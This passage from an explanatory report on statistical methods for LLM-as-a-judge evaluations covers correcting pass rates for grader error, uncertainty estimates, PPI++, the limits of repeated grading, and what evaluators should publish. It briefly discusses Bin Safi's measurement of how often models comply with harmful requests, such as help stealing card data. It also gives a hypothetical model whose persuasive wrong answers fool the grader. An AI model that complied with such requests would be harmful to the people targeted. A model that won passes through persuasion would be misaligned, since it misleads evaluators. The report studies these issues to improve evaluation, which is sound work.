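Publishing the number of responses in each class would have exposed the problem without any human labels. Bin Safi's rule flags any grader that uses a class no more than a third as often as the grader with the second-highest count for that class. It applies only to classes that a reasonably accurate grader assigns to at least 10% of responses. The rule can't detect a mistake that all the graders share. Human labels on a small sample suggested that about 28% of Gemma's responses complied, but Gemini's labels on the same sample gave 15%, so even Gemini, the standard, may have missed many cases.

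### Correcting a pass rate

Once the evaluator knows how often the grader errs, a formula can correct the overall pass rate. Let a be the share of correct responses that the grader passes and b the share of wrong responses that it passes. If the true pass rate is θ (theta), then

observed pass rate = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the grader passes 90% of correct responses and 15% of wrong ones. A model with an observed pass rate of 70% then has a true rate of (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 73.3%. A second model with an observed rate of 40% has a true rate of (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 33.3%. The correction widens the gap between the two models from 30 points to 40. An observed rate of 60% needs no correction because the false passes and false fails cancel. Observed rates above 60% are too low, and those below 60% are too high.

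Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models used as graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires a grader that does better than guessing, meaning that a is larger than b.

The formula can't compensate for a grader that misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that found only about 20% of the kinds of fault in conversations with a commercial AI agent. If a grader catches 20% of faulty conversations and raises no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 2% implies a true rate of 10%. A reported rate near zero is weak evidence that faults are rare, because the remaining faults may be ones the grader never detects.

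### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

The correction makes the result more uncertain, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the corrected rate, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of responses that only the grader judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses that people labeled:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

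The first term comes from the graded responses and the other two from the labels. Dividing by (a − b)² makes all three terms larger when the grader is weak.

Suppose the observed rate of 70% from above comes from 500 graded responses, and people have labeled another 200 responses from the same model, 147 as correct and 53 as wrong. The variance is about 0.0016, and its square root, the standard error, is 4.0 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that in each direction, from 65% to 81%.

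The evaluator could also ignore the grader and use the share of the 200 labeled responses that people passed, which has a standard error of only 3.1 points. With these error rates, the grader would have to judge about 4,200 responses before the corrected rate became as precise as the labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found a similar result on real data. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

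A method called PPI++ combines both sources. It starts from the people's pass rate on the labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's pass rates on the two sets:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (grader's rate on the other responses − grader's rate on the labeled responses)

The weight λ (lambda) depends on how well the grader's verdicts predict people's verdicts. If they don't help predict them, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. If people pass 72% of the labeled sample, the grader passes 68% of it and 70% of the other responses, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 72% + 0.5 × (70% − 68%) = 73%.

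| Method, with 200 labeled and 500 other responses | Standard error |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 3.1 points |
| Correction for the grader's error rates | 4.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.5 points |

Unlike PPI++, the simple correction remains valid when the labeled sample has a different share of correct responses from the full set, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore include extra bad responses in the labeled sample to measure b more precisely.

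*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether points made by two reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each with a new random draw of papers and of error rates. The paper states the main assumption, that those error rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

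### When the error rates differ between models

In a comparison of models, this assumption means a and b must be the same for every model. If the evaluator applies one pair of rates to all the models, the correction changes the gaps between their scores but never their order. It can't remove a bias in favor of one model, and can make that bias larger.

Suppose two models both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the grader passes 90% of each model's correct answers. It passes 15% of the first model's wrong answers but 30% of the second's, because the second writes more persuasively. The observed scores are then 60% and 66%. Correcting both with the grader's error rates on the first model gives 60% and 68%, which widens the second model's false lead from six points to eight.

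In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case on biology questions. Mistral Large graded two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose true accuracy was known.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
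| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The usual correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was actually ahead, and nothing in the interval indicated a problem. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. The grader's a − b, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader, was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so its scores were hardly worth correcting.

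On mathematics questions, the grader was better and its quality on the two models didn't differ detectably. But the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends labeling responses from each model, publishing a − b for each with a margin of error, and making a weaker claim if the values are low or far apart.

### What repeated rounds do to an average

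Grading every response several times reduces the noise in an average score much less than evaluators might expect. Most of the uncertainty usually comes from the choice of items, since a different set of questions would have given a different score. If each item is graded in r rounds and the rounds are averaged, then

standard error = √[(variance between items + variance within items / r) / number of items]

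The variance within items measures how much the grader's verdicts on the same response change between rounds. Suppose it is 0.05 and the variance between items is 0.19.

| Items | Rounds | Total gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.0 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1.0 point |

Five rounds on 500 items are no better than one round on 600, although they take four times as many gradings. Even unlimited rounds would only reduce the standard error to 1.95 points. If more items are available, grading them is a better use of the money.

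Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out. In Bin Safi's data on another set of 900 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts differed across three rounds on 12.1% of the items, but the share it labeled compliant stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%.

Repeated rounds help more when two models answer the same questions. A hard question is hard for both models, so some of the variation between items cancels when their scores are compared, but the grader's noise affects each model separately. Suppose the difference between the models' scores has a variance of 0.10 between items, and the grader's noise adds 0.05 for each model. With 500 items, using five rounds instead of one reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.0 to 1.5 points. Repeated rounds also matter when a single verdict has consequences, such as whether a student passes.

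None of these standard errors includes systematic error.

### What to publish

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluator produced it. The list below draws on the reporting lists of Bin Safi and Fiedler.

| What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The grader's exact version and settings | A newer version may grade differently |
| The full prompt, references, checks and passing rule | Small changes in wording can move the score |
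| The number of rounds and the threshold | A majority and a unanimous vote give different pass rates |
| The share of split votes | It shows how many verdicts were close |
| The number of responses in each class, including those with no verdict | An empty class or many failed runs would otherwise stay hidden |
| People's agreement with each other and with the grader | The first figure puts the second in context |
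| False passes and false fails for each model | Readers can correct the scores themselves |
| Raw and corrected scores with their margins of error | Small differences may be noise |

Changes to the grader's instructions need particular attention because they can change scores even when the responses stay the same. In Bin Safi's study, some responses to a request for help with stealing card data explained how to protect the data instead. Telling one grader to count such answers as evasions rather than refusals raised its share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

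Reports should count runs that end without a verdict separately, because they can easily be mistaken for rejections. In one test by Gupta and colleagues, a system that checks mathematical reasoning step by step accepted 19 of 90 attempts, rejected two, and hit technical errors on the other 69.

For a comparison of two models on the blue-sky task, a short report with invented numbers could read:

> We graded 500 responses from each model. A program counted the words, and a dated version of the grading model ran each of the other three checks three times, with two matching votes needed for a verdict. The appendix contains the prompt, the checks and the passing rule. Votes split on at least one check for 9% of responses, and two responses received no verdict. Two science teachers labeled another 200 responses from each model without seeing the model's name, with a kappa of 0.78. The grader passed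 90% of model A's correct responses and 15% of its wrong ones, compared with 91% and 17% for model B. The raw pass rates were 70% for A and 40% for B. After we corrected for the grader's error rates on each model, they were 73% (plus or minus 8 points) and 31% (plus or minus 9).
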